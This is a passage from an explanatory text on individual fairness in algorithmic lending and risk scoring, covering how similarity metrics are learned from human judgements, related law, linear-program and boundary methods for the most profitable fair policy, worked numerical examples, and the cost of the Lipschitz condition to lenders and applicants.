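Several researchers have tried to obtain the distance from human judgements instead of writing it down. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a fair-minded arbiter who knows the field and can compare people but can't state a formula. Asking the arbiter for the distance between every two people is impractical, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs and few people can produce consistent numbers. Ilvento therefore relies mainly on the easier question of whether person a is closer to b or to c.

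The method picks one person as a reference point and proceeds as follows:

1. Use the easy question to sort everyone else by distance from the reference person.
2. Ask for a numerical distance for the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen error, split the list in half and repeat for each half. Otherwise give everyone in that stretch the same number.
3. Take the distance between any two people to be the difference between their distances from the reference person.

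Sorting 1,000 applicants takes on the order of 10,000 easy questions. With an error of 0.05, the number of hard questions is on the order of 20.

The third step underestimates the distance for most pairs and, apart from the small rounding error, never overestimates it. If the reference person is 0.3 from one applicant and 0.5 from another, the true distance between those two could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the method uses 0.2. Ilvento's central observation is that underestimates are safe because they make the condition stricter. Any policy that satisfies it for the estimated distances also satisfies it for the true ones. However, the stricter condition gives the lender less freedom to treat applicants differently. For example, two applicants who are both 0.3 from the reference person get an estimated distance of zero and must have the same chance, even if they are 0.6 apart. Repeating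 the procedure with several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the error.

Ilvento's guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the arbiter. There must be only one arbiter, or all arbiters must agree. The arbiter must also be free of explicit bias, keep the same opinions and answer consistently. Ilvento also analyses an arbiter who gives somewhat inaccurate numbers and may declare a comparison too close to call, but still assumes a fixed limit on the arbiter's errors.

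Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow the arbiter to make mistakes. They assume that the arbiter is more likely to answer correctly when the difference in distance is larger. For example, if the squared distances from a to b and to c are 1 and 2, the arbiter picks b as closer to a about 73% of the time. Their algorithm roughly estimates a Mahalanobis matrix from the answers, then improves the estimate step by step. They tested it on artificial data and on real records, including credit-card defaults. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance. The classifiers' fairness measured under that distance differed by less than one percent from their fairness measured under the true one.

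Olson and colleagues simulated the answers to these questions instead of asking people. They invented a true distance for each dataset and generated the answers from the same formula their algorithm assumes. They also used half of all possible questions, which comes to hundreds of thousands of answers when 120 people are being compared. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a distance of the right form when one exists, but not whether people have such a distance in mind.

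### What people actually answer

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) bases its measure of similarity on human judgments. Ten annotators judged whether pairs of defendants were similar, using cards that left out race. The 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants came from COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The annotators' agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority judgments for each population, scaled so that pairs within distance 1 count as similar.

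Shah then asked how large a difference in risk score is acceptable between two similar defendants, which can't be determined from the distance alone. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs. The typical Black respondent accepted a gap of about 0.039 half the time, and the typical white respondent accepted a gap of about 0.063 half the time, though the data don't establish a real difference between the two panels. If the permitted gap grows in proportion to distance, these results imply an L of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. Two defendants could then have scores of 0 and 1 only if the distance between them were at least about twenty times the distance at which people stop calling two defendants similar. Shah warns that proportional growth is an extra assumption, because the respondents judged only similar pairs.

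These tolerances concern risk scores, so a lender can't simply adopt them for chances of approval. Shah shows why by moving all of a model's scores towards 0.5 until the gaps between them were a tenth of their original size. Every violation in the test disappeared, but a court that detained everyone scoring above 0.5 would have made the same decisions as before. The bandit condition applies to the chances themselves, so shrinking the gaps between them does change what happens to people.

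Another approach uses existing records. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) fits distances to people's ratings of individual defendants, on the grounds that institutions are more likely to have old ratings of single cases than judgments of how similar two cases are. This is convenient, but any prejudice in the old ratings can carry over into the distance.

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods that start from examples of people or things that a decision should treat alike. FACE takes a group of such examples, finds the directions in which its members differ most, and ignores those directions when measuring distance. EXPLORE takes pairs labeled "comparable" or "not comparable" and finds the distance that best predicts the labels. FACE uses large groups more efficiently,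 but it can discard relevant information if the members of a group also differ in ways that matter for the decision. EXPLORE works better with such examples.

The researchers tested both FACE and EXPLORE on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and might be used in software that screens CVs. For FACE, they used 1,200 popular New York baby names as the group of similar items, since a person's name shouldn't affect a job application. One test measured how strongly names suggesting different races were linked to pleasant or unpleasant words. The effect size was 1.36 in the original embeddings and between 0.17 and 0.62 with the learned distances. EXPLORE and the best version of FACE each removed five of seven unwanted associations, while sensible ones, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained.

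Names are an easy case because almost everyone agrees that they are irrelevant. For a dataset of 48,842 adults, Mukherjee and colleagues used income instead. They called two people of opposite sex comparable if both earned above $50,000 or both earned below it, and called people on opposite sides of that line incomparable. A woman whose employer underpaid her could therefore be incomparable to an equally able man on a higher salary. They afterwards removed a direction that predicts sex, but they still learned the distance from labels based on recorded pay, with no adjustment for unfair pay.

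### Which features people think should count

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether race, sex or age should count when judging how similar two people are. They showed 234 participants 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had rated one defendant as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, and others also saw race, sex or age. If seeing a feature made participants more willing to accept the opposite ratings, that would suggest they considered it a relevant difference.

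The feature made no significant difference. Participants called the opposite ratings fair 54% of the time when they saw only criminal records, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. But they treated race and age differently in their written explanations. Race came up in 13 explanations, and in 11 of those participants called the ratings unfair and dismissed race as a reason. Age came up in 66, and in 41 of those participants used it to justify the different ratings, often arguing that a younger person has more time to reoffend.

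Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distance should consider age and sex but ignore race. The experiment alone is weak support for this, and they rely partly on legal arguments, such as the lighter scrutiny that American courts give to age distinctions. The baseline results also fit poorly with individual fairness, because more than half of the judgements accepted opposite ratings for defendants whom the researchers had selected as highly similar. Either the participants saw important differences that the researchers' measure missed, or many of them don't think similar people must get similar results.

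### When the measure changes

If society keeps revising the distance, as Dwork and colleagues expect, lenders will sometimes have to adjust their scores to fit a new one. Shah calculates how far the scores must move. Suppose two people have scores of 0 and 0.4, and a new standard permits a gap of only 0.1. The smallest adjustment raises the lower score to 0.15 and lowers the higher one to 0.25. If the new standard is looser than the old one, the scores do not need to change.

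Meeting several possible standards at once can require much larger changes to scores than meeting any one of them. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One proposed standard limits the gap between the first and second person, and between the third and fourth, to 1/6. Another limits only the gap between the second and third, also to 1/6. Either standard can be met without moving any score by more than 1/12. Meeting both requires moving some scores by 1/4, three times as much, because the limits now form a chain that holds the first and last person within 1/2 of each other. Shah proves that, with n people, the required change can be up to n − 1 times as large as for a single standard. Deciding which people count as similar before adjusting the scores can therefore avoid larger changes.

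### From individuals to groups

The distance also determines how much the condition protects groups. Dwork and colleagues show that two groups must have similar approval rates if the earthmover distance between them is small, meaning that their members are close together on average after the best possible matching. They also show that if no distance exceeds 1 and the distances already include the scaling, some policy that satisfies the condition produces a gap in approval rates as large as the earthmover distance. The condition therefore allows a large gap between groups that are far apart.

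Dwork and colleagues give an example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Ninety people in the minority have low credit scores, and so do 90 of the 900 people in the majority. Suppose the distance between two people is 0 if their scores are similar and 1 if one score is low and the other is high. A lender may then approve everyone with a high score and nobody with a low one, which means approving 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. If the regulator instead set the distance between low and high scores at 0.25, the two groups' approval rates could differ by at most 20 percentage points.

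A hostile lender could exploit the gap. Suppose it shows people with high scores an advertisement for a cheap loan and people with low scores one for a more expensive loan, which may be reasonable. If it replaces the second advertisement with an insulting message that drives away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, it still satisfies the condition because it treats everyone with a low score identically.

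Requiring equal rates on top of the Lipschitz condition can overcorrect by preventing the lender from using the score at all. If every member of the minority had a low score, the Lipschitz condition would require the lender to treat low scorers in the majority like the minority, and equal rates would require it to treat the minority like the average member of the majority. High scorers would then have to get the same average treatment as low scorers.

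Dwork and colleagues suggest changing the distance between groups instead. If members of the minority have had fewer opportunities, their strongest applicants may be comparable to the majority's strongest, even if their scores differ. One way to reflect this is to measure distance by rank within each group, so that two people who each outscore 90% of their own group are at distance zero. The two groups would then have the same distribution of ranks, and every policy that satisfies the Lipschitz condition would give them equal approval rates. But two people from different groups with the same raw score could be far apart.

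A regulator can't avoid this choice by comparing people only within their own group. Shah points out that this rule would let a lender score everyone in one group 0 and everyone in the other 1.

### Does the distance assume what it should prove?

The choice between raw scores and ranks depends on what causes the difference in scores. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the features institutions record. A lender cares about someone's ability and willingness to repay but sees only a file. If files accurately reflect these qualities for everyone, the distance between files is a reasonable measure of similarity. If files systematically understate one group's ability to repay, people who are alike look different, and the Lipschitz condition allows the lender to treat them differently.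 The recorded data can't settle which assumption is right, because nobody observes the underlying qualities directly.

Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness. Treating similar people similarly isn't enough, and a distance learned from people may reproduce their implicit biases. Ilvento's arbiter, for example, has no explicit bias but could still be prejudiced without knowing it. Fleisher also argues that choosing the distance requires moral judgements in advance, so the definition gives little guidance to anyone who doesn't already know what is fair. In many tasks, the relevant values may not be comparable on one scale. A lender might care about both past reliability and recent hardship, and there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other.

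Mukherjee and colleagues think people agree more than they disagree about fairness in many fields, and that a distance can at least encode what they agree on. This is convincing for names on a CV, but less so for criminal records, where Shah's annotators agreed only moderately. Even so, critics can challenge a published distance more easily than an unstated one, because they can see, for example, that a lender counts postcode as a difference.

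In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) argues that individual and group fairness can express the same egalitarian principles, and that they appear to conflict because people apply the measures without asking where the unfairness arises. On this view, someone who believes that past discrimination lowered a group's scores has a reason to change the distance metric, and need not give up individual fairness. Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from the legal idea of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to consider each case on its own facts. A formula that compares recorded features can't do that, however carefully someone chooses the weights.

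### What the law requires

According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American statute or regulation makes individual fairness a technical requirement, though they trace the idea to how courts interpret the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may not, for example, demand more documents from a minority applicant than from a "similarly situated" non-minority applicant. But the commentary gives no formula for deciding who is similarly situated.

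For two applicants who differ only in sex or race, the ban on discrimination has much the same effect as setting their distance to zero. It doesn't limit how sharply chances may change with income or credit score, so a lender may approve Ana at 0.601 and decline Ben at 0.599. Age is harder to express as a distance, because a distance is symmetric and the rule on age protects only elderly applicants. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them.

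A lottery is also hard to reconcile with the duty to give declined applicants specific reasons. If Ben had almost the same chance as Ana but lost the draw, his credit score explains only part of the decision.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and developers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Like the American rules, the Act neither defines a distance between applicants nor limits how much their chances may differ.

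## Computing the best fair policy when the rewards are known

Once someone has chosen the distance and L, the lender can look for the policy that earns the most within those limits. This is easiest if the lender already knows every applicant's reward gap, which for a loan is the expected profit. A real lender has to estimate the gaps from its own loans, but it can then run the same calculation on the estimates.

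### The linear program

Suppose there are n applicants. Write Δ_i for the reward gap of applicant i and p_i for that person's chance of approval. The lender has to

maximise Δ₁p₁ + Δ₂p₂ + … + Δ_n p_n

subject to 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1 for every applicant i,

and |p_i − p_j| ≤ L · d(x_i, x_j) for every two applicants i and j.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum of the unknowns and every limit applies to such a sum. Each limit on an absolute value fits this form because it can be written as two linear inequalities, one limiting p_i − p_j and the other p_j − p_i. Standard software solves linear programs efficiently and finds the best policy overall, not just one that is better than similar policies.

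The first version, from Dwork and colleagues, minimises an expected loss and allows any number of possible decisions, with one unknown for each pair of person and decision. The stricter form of their definition, which compares ratios of probabilities, also gives a linear program. They didn't want to rely on the company's good faith, so they proposed that a trusted holder of the data do the classifying. In their credit-card example, the tracking network would hold the data, and Capital One could express its preferences only through the losses it assigned to each possible decision. Whatever losses it chose, the result would satisfy the fairness condition.

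The number of limits grows with the square of the number of applicants. For 10,000 applicants, there are about 50 million pairs. If the file contains only a score, the lender can sort applicants by score and compare only neighbors, which takes 9,999 comparisons. If each neighboring pair complies, every other pair does too, because distances along a line add up. With several features there is no such ordering, and in general the program needs every pair.

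### A case with four applicants

Suppose that L = 2 and four people apply for a loan.

| Applicant | Score | Expected profit | Best chance without the condition | Best fair chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.30 | −$200 | 0 | 0 |
| Farid | 0.45 | −$50 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Grace | 0.55 | $60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hugo | 0.80 | $300 | 1 | 1 |

Without the fairness condition, the lender would approve Grace and Hugo and expect to earn $360. But Farid and Grace are only 0.10 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.2. Approving everyone would satisfy the condition but earn only $110. The best fair policy approves Hugo with certainty, Grace with probability 0.5 and Farid with probability 0.3, for expected earnings of $300 + $30 − $15 = $315.

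To see that no fair policy earns more, write each person's chance as p with their initial. The expected profit is −200p_E − 50p_F + 60p_G + 300p_H, which is the same as

300p_H + 60(p_G − p_F) + 10(p_F − p_E) − 190p_E.

Hugo's chance can't exceed 1, so the first term is at most 300. Grace's chance can exceed Farid's by at most 0.2, and Farid's can exceed Eva's by at most 0.3, so the next two terms are at most 12 and 3. The last term can't be positive, so the total is at most $315. Only the policy in the table reaches all four maximums.

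Farid gets a chance of 0.3 even though the lender expects to lose money on him. Raising his chance by one percentage point costs the lender 50 cents, but it lets the lender raise Grace's chance by a point too, which earns 60 cents. The lender keeps raising both until Farid's chance is 0.3 above Eva's. Going further would require raising Eva's chance as well, which would cost another $2 a point and outweigh the 10-cent gain.

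The policy uses the full permitted differences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 between neighbours, so all three limits bind, but they cost the lender different amounts. Relaxing the limit between Farid and Grace by 0.01 would earn the lender 60 cents, and relaxing the one between Eva and Farid by the same amount would earn it 10 cents. Relaxing the limit between Grace and Hugo would earn nothing, because Hugo's approval is already certain and Farid's chance limits Grace's. Tightening that limit by 0.01 would still cost $1.90, because the cheapest way to keep Hugo's approval certain would be to raise the other three chances by 0.01 each.

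### Applicants outside the calculation

The program sets chances only for the people in it. Dwork and colleagues point out that a decision-maker with only a sample of the population must also extend the rule to everyone else. The McShane extension, based on a theorem E. J. McShane published in 1934, extends the rule without weakening the condition.

A new applicant with context x must have a chance within L · d(x, x_i) of every existing applicant's chance. Each existing applicant therefore sets a maximum and a minimum for the newcomer. The upper envelope U(x) is the lowest of the maximums, and the lower envelope M(x) is the highest of the minimums:

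U(x) = min over i of [p_i + L · d(x, x_i)]

M(x) = max over i of [p_i − L · d(x, x_i)]

If U(x) is above 1, the lender uses 1, and if M(x) is below 0, it uses 0. Suppose someone with a score of 0.50 applies to the lender in the example.

| Existing applicant | Chance | L × distance | Maximum for the newcomer | Minimum for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Farid | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
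| Grace | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hugo | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The lowest maximum and the highest minimum are both 0.4, so the newcomer's chance has to be 0.4. Every other score between Eva's and Hugo's also allows only one chance. Their scores are 0.5 apart, the shortest distance over which the chance can rise from 0 to 1 when L = 2, so it has to rise in a straight line. Outside that range the lender has some freedom. Someone with a score of 0.20 may get any chance from 0 to 0.2, and someone with a score of 0.90 any chance from 0.8 to 1.

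Each envelope itself satisfies the fairness condition. Moving from x to x' changes each distance d(x, x_i) by at most d(x, x'), so every maximum changes by at most L · d(x, x'), and so does the lowest of them. Cutting the result off at 0 and 1 never moves two people's chances further apart. *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) proves a general version of the theorem for functions whose values must stay within an interval. *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* (2018) notes that, in classical mathematics, the construction works from any nonempty starting set, so the list of existing applicants doesn't have to be finite.

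The argument assumes that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one person to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Distances defined by norms always have this property, but distances based on people's judgements may not. Suppose annotators put person A at 0.1 from B, and B at 0.1 from C, but A at 0.5 from C. With L = 1, a program that includes only A and C may give them chances of 0 and 0.5. When B applies, B's chance must be at most 0.1 because of A and at least 0.4 because of C, which is impossible. Such a distance therefore has to be repaired before the lender uses it, for instance by reducing the distance from A to C to 0.2, the length of the route through B.

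### Where the lotteries occur

Xue and colleagues prove that, when the reward gap is a weighted sum of the features, the best fair policy uses lotteries only within a distance of 1/L from the decision boundary. Beyond that distance, it approves every applicant with a positive expected profit and declines every applicant with a negative one, as it would without the fairness condition.

The lender deciding on Ana and Ben has its boundary at a score of 0.6. If L is 5, then 1/L is 0.2, so the lender can use lotteries only for scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Its expected profit on a loan is 1,000 × (score − 0.6) dollars, so it never uses a lottery for an applicant on whom it expects to make or lose more than $200.

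Xue and colleagues prove this by showing how to improve any policy that uses a lottery further away. Suppose a policy gives applicants with a score of 0.85 a 0.9 chance.

1. Draw a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at a score of 0.85 and falls by 5 per unit of score on each side. On the left it reaches zero at 0.65, before the boundary, so everyone under the tent is profitable.
2. Give each person the larger of their old chance and the height of the tent. Both functions satisfy the condition with L = 5, and taking the larger of two such functions preserves it.
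3. Only profitable people's chances have risen, and for a score of 0.85 the chance has gone from 0.9 to 1. The lender earns more, so the old policy wasn't the best fair one.

An upside-down tent does the same for unprofitable applicants. With several features, a straight line from a profitable person to an unprofitable one must cross the boundary, so a profitable person more than 1/L from the boundary has no unprofitable neighbour within 1/L. The tent again covers only profitable people. The proof assumes that some applicants have scores near 0.85, because otherwise changing the chance at those scores would earn nothing.

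The randomisation band is often narrower than the 2/L that this result allows. With one feature, the chance can rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of only 1/L. If scores are spread evenly, the lender's band runs from 0.5 to 0.7, with a chance of one half at the boundary.

### How the boundary determines everyone's chances

The lender can also simplify its search by first choosing the approval chances for people on the decision boundary. Approving or rejecting them yields the same profit, because the reward gap there is zero, but their chances limit everyone else's. Xue and colleagues prove that once these chances are set, the best policy for everyone else follows directly.

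Take any policy that satisfies the condition, and keep its chances on the boundary fixed. Raise each profitable applicant's chance as far as the boundary chances allow, to the upper envelope or 1, whichever is lower. Reduce each unprofitable applicant's chance to the lower envelope or 0, whichever is higher. None of these changes reduces the lender's expected profit.

The new policy must still satisfy the condition. Two people on the same side of the boundary get their chances from the same envelope, so their chances satisfy it. If one person is profitable and the other isn't, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point h. The profitable person's chance exceeds the chance at h by at most L times their distance from h, and the unprofitable person's chance falls below it by at most L times their own distance from h. These distances add up to the distance between the two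 people because h lies on the line between them. The profitable person's chance therefore exceeds the other's by at most L times the distance between them, as the condition requires. A similar argument applies when the unprofitable person has the higher chance.

So the lender only has to search over the chances on the boundary. With one feature, the boundary is a single point, so the lender only has to find one number. Suppose the boundary in the four-applicant example is at 0.50, and call the chance there q. Grace's chance is then q + 0.1 and Hugo's is q + 0.6, both capped at 1. Farid's is q − 0.1 and Eva's is q − 0.4, both with a minimum of 0. The expected profit is $284 at q = 0.3, $315 at q = 0.4 and $296 at q = 0.5. The best q is 0.4, which gives the same four chances as the linear program.

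With two features the boundary is a line, and the lender has to choose a chance for every point on it. Xue and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Solve the linear program for the applicants on record.
2. Use the upper envelope of those applicants' chances to set the chances on the boundary.
3. Set everyone else's chance from the boundary, as high as possible on the profitable side and as low as possible on the other.

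Stopping after the linear program and using the upper envelope for everybody would also be fair, but it would waste money. In the example, this policy would give someone with a score of 0.20 a chance of 0.2, although the lender would lose more on that person than on Eva. The third step reduces this chance to 0.

The three steps also give the best possible result for the applicants on record. No fair policy can earn more from those applicants than the program's optimum, because the chances it gives them satisfy the program's limits. The policy from the three steps earns at least that much, because the last step can only improve on the optimum.

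Finding a new applicant's exact chance can still be slow. With the ℓ1 distance, Xue and colleagues have a quick method for applicants on the profitable side, but for those on the unprofitable side they have to solve a mixed-integer program, a harder problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program has a yes-or-no unknown for each feature of each applicant on record, so 10,000 applicants with three features require 30,000 of these unknowns.

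There can be more than one best fair policy. Xue and colleagues give an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward gap for an applicant with score x is x − 1/2. With L = 0.5, the lender can let the chance of approval rise from 0 for the lowest score to 0.5 for the highest, or from 0.5 to 1. Both policies earn the same because the average reward gap is zero, so raising everyone's chance equally does not change the lender's expected reward. Applicants would prefer the second policy, but neither the fairness condition nor profit gives the lender a reason to choose it.

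### Why it matters who else applies

An unconstrained lender only needs to know whether an applicant is profitable. Under the fairness condition, it must also consider how many applicants are on each side of the boundary, because a higher chance of a loan at the boundary earns it more from profitable applicants but loses it more on unprofitable ones. The table shows what happens in the example when several applicants have the same file as Grace or Farid.

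| Applicants | Eva's chance | Farid's chance | Grace's chance | Hugo's chance | Expected profit | Profit without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | $315 | $360 |
| Five like Grace, one of each other | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | $460 | $600 |
| Eight like Farid, one of each other | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | $222 | $360 |

Without the condition, the lender would approve everyone like Grace and Hugo and nobody else in all three cases. Under the condition, Eva's chance rises from 0 to 0.5 when more people like Grace apply, although nothing about Eva has changed, because the lender earns enough from Grace's group to accept a larger expected loss on Eva. When many people like Farid apply, the lender gains more by declining them all than by approving Hugo for certain, so Hugo's chance falls to 0.7.

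Applicants on the same day still don't affect each other's chances, because the lender sets its policy in advance. But the lender chooses that policy for the whole population it expects, so a marketing campaign that attracts many people like Grace would be a reason to change the policy.

Xue and colleagues' simulations include two populations in which most people are on one side of the boundary. Both have two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, with similarity measured by the ℓ1 distance. In one of them, the favourable decision is better for 98% of people, and the reward gap is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2. With L = 2, the best fair policy gives people on the boundary a chance of 0.8. Even the least profitable person, with zero on both features, has a chance of 0.4. Lowering the chances of the unprofitable 2% would mean turning away too many profitable people nearby.

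In the other population, the reward gap is 0.27x₁ + x₂ − 0.82, and the favourable decision is better for only 31.5% of people. The best chance varies along the boundary. With L = 0.5, it is 0.09 at the boundary for people with x₁ = 0, of whom 18% are profitable, and about 0.23 for people with x₁ = 1, of whom 45% are profitable.

Even a lender that knew every applicant's expected profit would therefore need to know how applicants are distributed, especially near the boundary. This makes a fair policy harder to learn than an unconstrained one.

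### More decisions and other kinds of reward

Xue and colleagues' results about the boundary apply when there are two possible decisions. Dwork and colleagues' linear program can handle more, but its answer is then harder to extend to new applicants. For example, if the lender can offer a standard rate, offer a higher rate or decline, applying the upper envelope to each decision separately can produce three probabilities that add up to more than one.

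There are also more boundaries, because each pair of decisions can have its own. Ten decisions can have 45 boundaries, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of decisions. Where boundaries meet, a person may be close to several of them. Xue and colleagues leave this case open, but suggest that it might be easier to apply the Lipschitz condition to people's expected rewards or utilities than to the probabilities of each decision.

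They also assume linear rewards, which make the boundary flat. They extend the results to rewards that are a known increasing function of a weighted sum, as in many models that predict probabilities, because such a function doesn't change which decision is better. The argument that the boundary determines everyone's chances should also work for a curved boundary, as long as the reward gap changes continuously. The argument requires only that the line between any profitable person and any unprofitable one contains a boundary point, and that distances add up along that line, as they do with norms.

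If the reward gap jumps, as it does at the income limit of a state loan guarantee, there may be nobody whose gap is exactly zero, and so no boundary from which to set the other chances. The lender could still use the linear program and the McShane extension, which require only a reward gap for each applicant on record and a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

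## Deciding how strict to be, and what it costs

The Lipschitz constant L largely determines how much a fair policy costs the lender. Xue and colleagues calculate this cost exactly for a simple case with one feature and prove general results about how it behaves.

### A case with an exact answer

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward gap for someone with score x is x − 1/2. If one unit of reward is $1,000, the lender expects to make $500 on the best applicant, lose $500 on the worst and break even at a score of 0.5. Without a fairness condition, it approves the half of applicants who score above 0.5. Their average gap is 1/4, so the lender earns 1/8 per applicant, or $125.

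At L = 0, everyone must have the same chance. The average gap over all applicants is zero, so every such policy has an average reward of zero, and the loss from fairness is the full 1/8.

When L is between 0 and 1 and the chance at the boundary is q, someone whose score is t above the boundary can have a chance of at most q + Lt, and someone t below it must have at least q − Lt. At these limits, the lender gains t(q + Lt) from the first person and loses t(q − Lt) on the second, for a net gain of 2Lt² whatever q is. Adding this up for t from 0 to 1/2 gives L/12, so the cost is 1/8 − L/12. A straight line with slope L achieves this, and it fits between 0 and 1 because the chance rises by only L from the lowest score to the highest.

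Above L = 1, the line reaches both 0 and 1 within the range of scores. The problem is symmetric around the boundary, and the best q is 1/2. The chance then reaches 1 at a distance of 1/(2L) above the boundary. Someone at a smaller distance t above it is declined with probability 1/2 − Lt, which costs the lender t(1/2 − Lt) on average. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1/(2L) gives 1/(48L²). The lender loses the same amount below the boundary by approving people it would rather decline, so the total cost is 1/(24L²).

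| L | Cost per applicant | In dollars | Share of the maximum cost | Applicants who face a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | $125.00 | 100% | Undetermined |
| 0.5 | 1/12 | $83.33 | 67% | All |
| 1 | 1/24 | $41.67 | 33% | All |
| 2 | 1/96 | $10.42 | 8.3% | Half |
| 5 | 1/600 | $1.67 | 1.3% | A fifth |

The lottery share at L = 0 is undetermined because the lender does equally well by approving everyone, declining everyone or flipping a coin. For L ≥ 1, the share is 1/L.

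Most of the saving from a looser condition comes at low values of L. Raising L from 1 to 2 saves the lender $31 per applicant, while raising it from 5 to 10 saves only $1.25.

### Why doubling L cuts the cost to a quarter

The cost per applicant is the share of applicants who face a lottery multiplied by the average loss on each. At L = 2, half of applicants face a lottery, and the lender loses an average of $20.83 on each. At L = 4, a quarter do, and the average loss is $10.42 because they are closer to the boundary, where less money is at stake. Both factors halve, so the cost falls from $10.42 per applicant to $2.60.

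Xue and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any number of features. Once L is large enough, the reward lost to fairness lies between two fixed multiples of 1/L². They assume that the reward gap is a weighted sum of the features, that the boundary runs through the interior of the range of possible files, and that applicants are spread across that whole range without being packed too densely into any part of it. The last assumption matters because the loss depends on how many applicants score near the boundary. If nobody scored between 0.4 and 0.6, a lender with its boundary at 0.5 could satisfy the condition at L = 5 without any lotteries and lose no reward. If twice as many people as usual scored near the boundary, the loss would be about twice as large.

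The theorem also gives an upper bound on the cost for every positive L, which the paper prints as 1/L² with no constant. That can't be right without a constant, because the cost depends on the units of reward. In the example, the cost at L = 5 is $1.67, but 1/L² is 0.04. The paper's proof does include a constant, which depends on how densely applicants are packed and how steeply the reward gap rises. With that constant, the bound for the example is $40, which is correct but loose. A lender should therefore use the theorem to learn how the cost changes with L, and calculate the amount from its own data.

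When L is near 0, raising it slightly saves little compared with L = 0. The saving is at most proportional to L, and in the example it is L/12. The possible saving also depends on how evenly matched the two decisions are. If the boundary were at 0.6 instead of 0.5, a lender that had to treat everyone alike would decline everyone and forgo $80 per applicant, rather than $125.

Xue and colleagues also computed cost curves for populations with one to four features, at 81 values of L from 0.02 to 10. The features were spread evenly or in a bell shape, and had equal or unequal effects on the reward gap. For L between 3 and 10, the cost fell roughly in proportion to 1/L², with slopes close to −2 on a log-log graph. Below L = 0.1, the cost stayed near its maximum. In all the populations, each of the two decisions was best for half of the people, so the curves are less informative about a lender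 that should decline most applicants.

### Who bears the cost

Strictness affects more than the lender's profit. In the opening example, the lender's boundary is at 0.6. Suppose the score is the applicant's probability of repaying, a repaid loan earns $400, and a default loses $600. The expected profit is then the same as before. These loans are very risky, but the round numbers make the effects easy to follow.

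Under the cut-off rule, the lender approves 400 of every 1,000 applicants, 80 of whom default, and earns $80,000. With L = 5, applicants who score between 0.5 and 0.7 face a lottery. The lender still makes 400 loans on average, but to slightly different people:

- Of the 100 applicants between 0.6 and 0.7, all of whom would have got a loan, 25 are now turned away.
- Of the 100 applicants between 0.5 and 0.6, none of whom would have got one, 25 are now approved.

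The people turned away would have repaid 63% of the time, and those who replace them repay 57% of the time. The lender therefore has 1.7 more defaults per 1,000 applicants and earns about $1,670 less. If it passed this loss on to borrowers, each loan would cost about $4 more.

People just above the cut-off lose more. Someone with a score of 0.61 goes from certain approval to a 55% chance. That person did nothing to deserve the change, and may reasonably object to giving up a loan for the sake of someone less likely to repay.

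The people just below the cut-off gain a chance of a loan, but the loan may not help them. Of the 25 who get one, about 11 default, which can damage their credit records and leave them with a debt they can't pay. The Lipschitz condition treats approval as the favourable decision for everybody, and the lender's expected profit doesn't include harm to the borrower. If defaulting is bad enough, a borrower with a 43% risk of it might have been better off with a refusal. This objection is much weaker when lenders or other institutions allocate something that can't hurt the recipient, such as a place on a training course.

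### The case for lotteries

The philosopher John Broome provides the best-known defence of lotteries. He argues that people can have claims to a good, which are reasons of fairness for them to receive it, and that a weaker claim still counts when someone else's is slightly stronger. If there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives each person at least a chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to algorithms. In their example, two patients need the same kidney, and one would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always giving it to the first patient would ignore a claim that is almost as strong.

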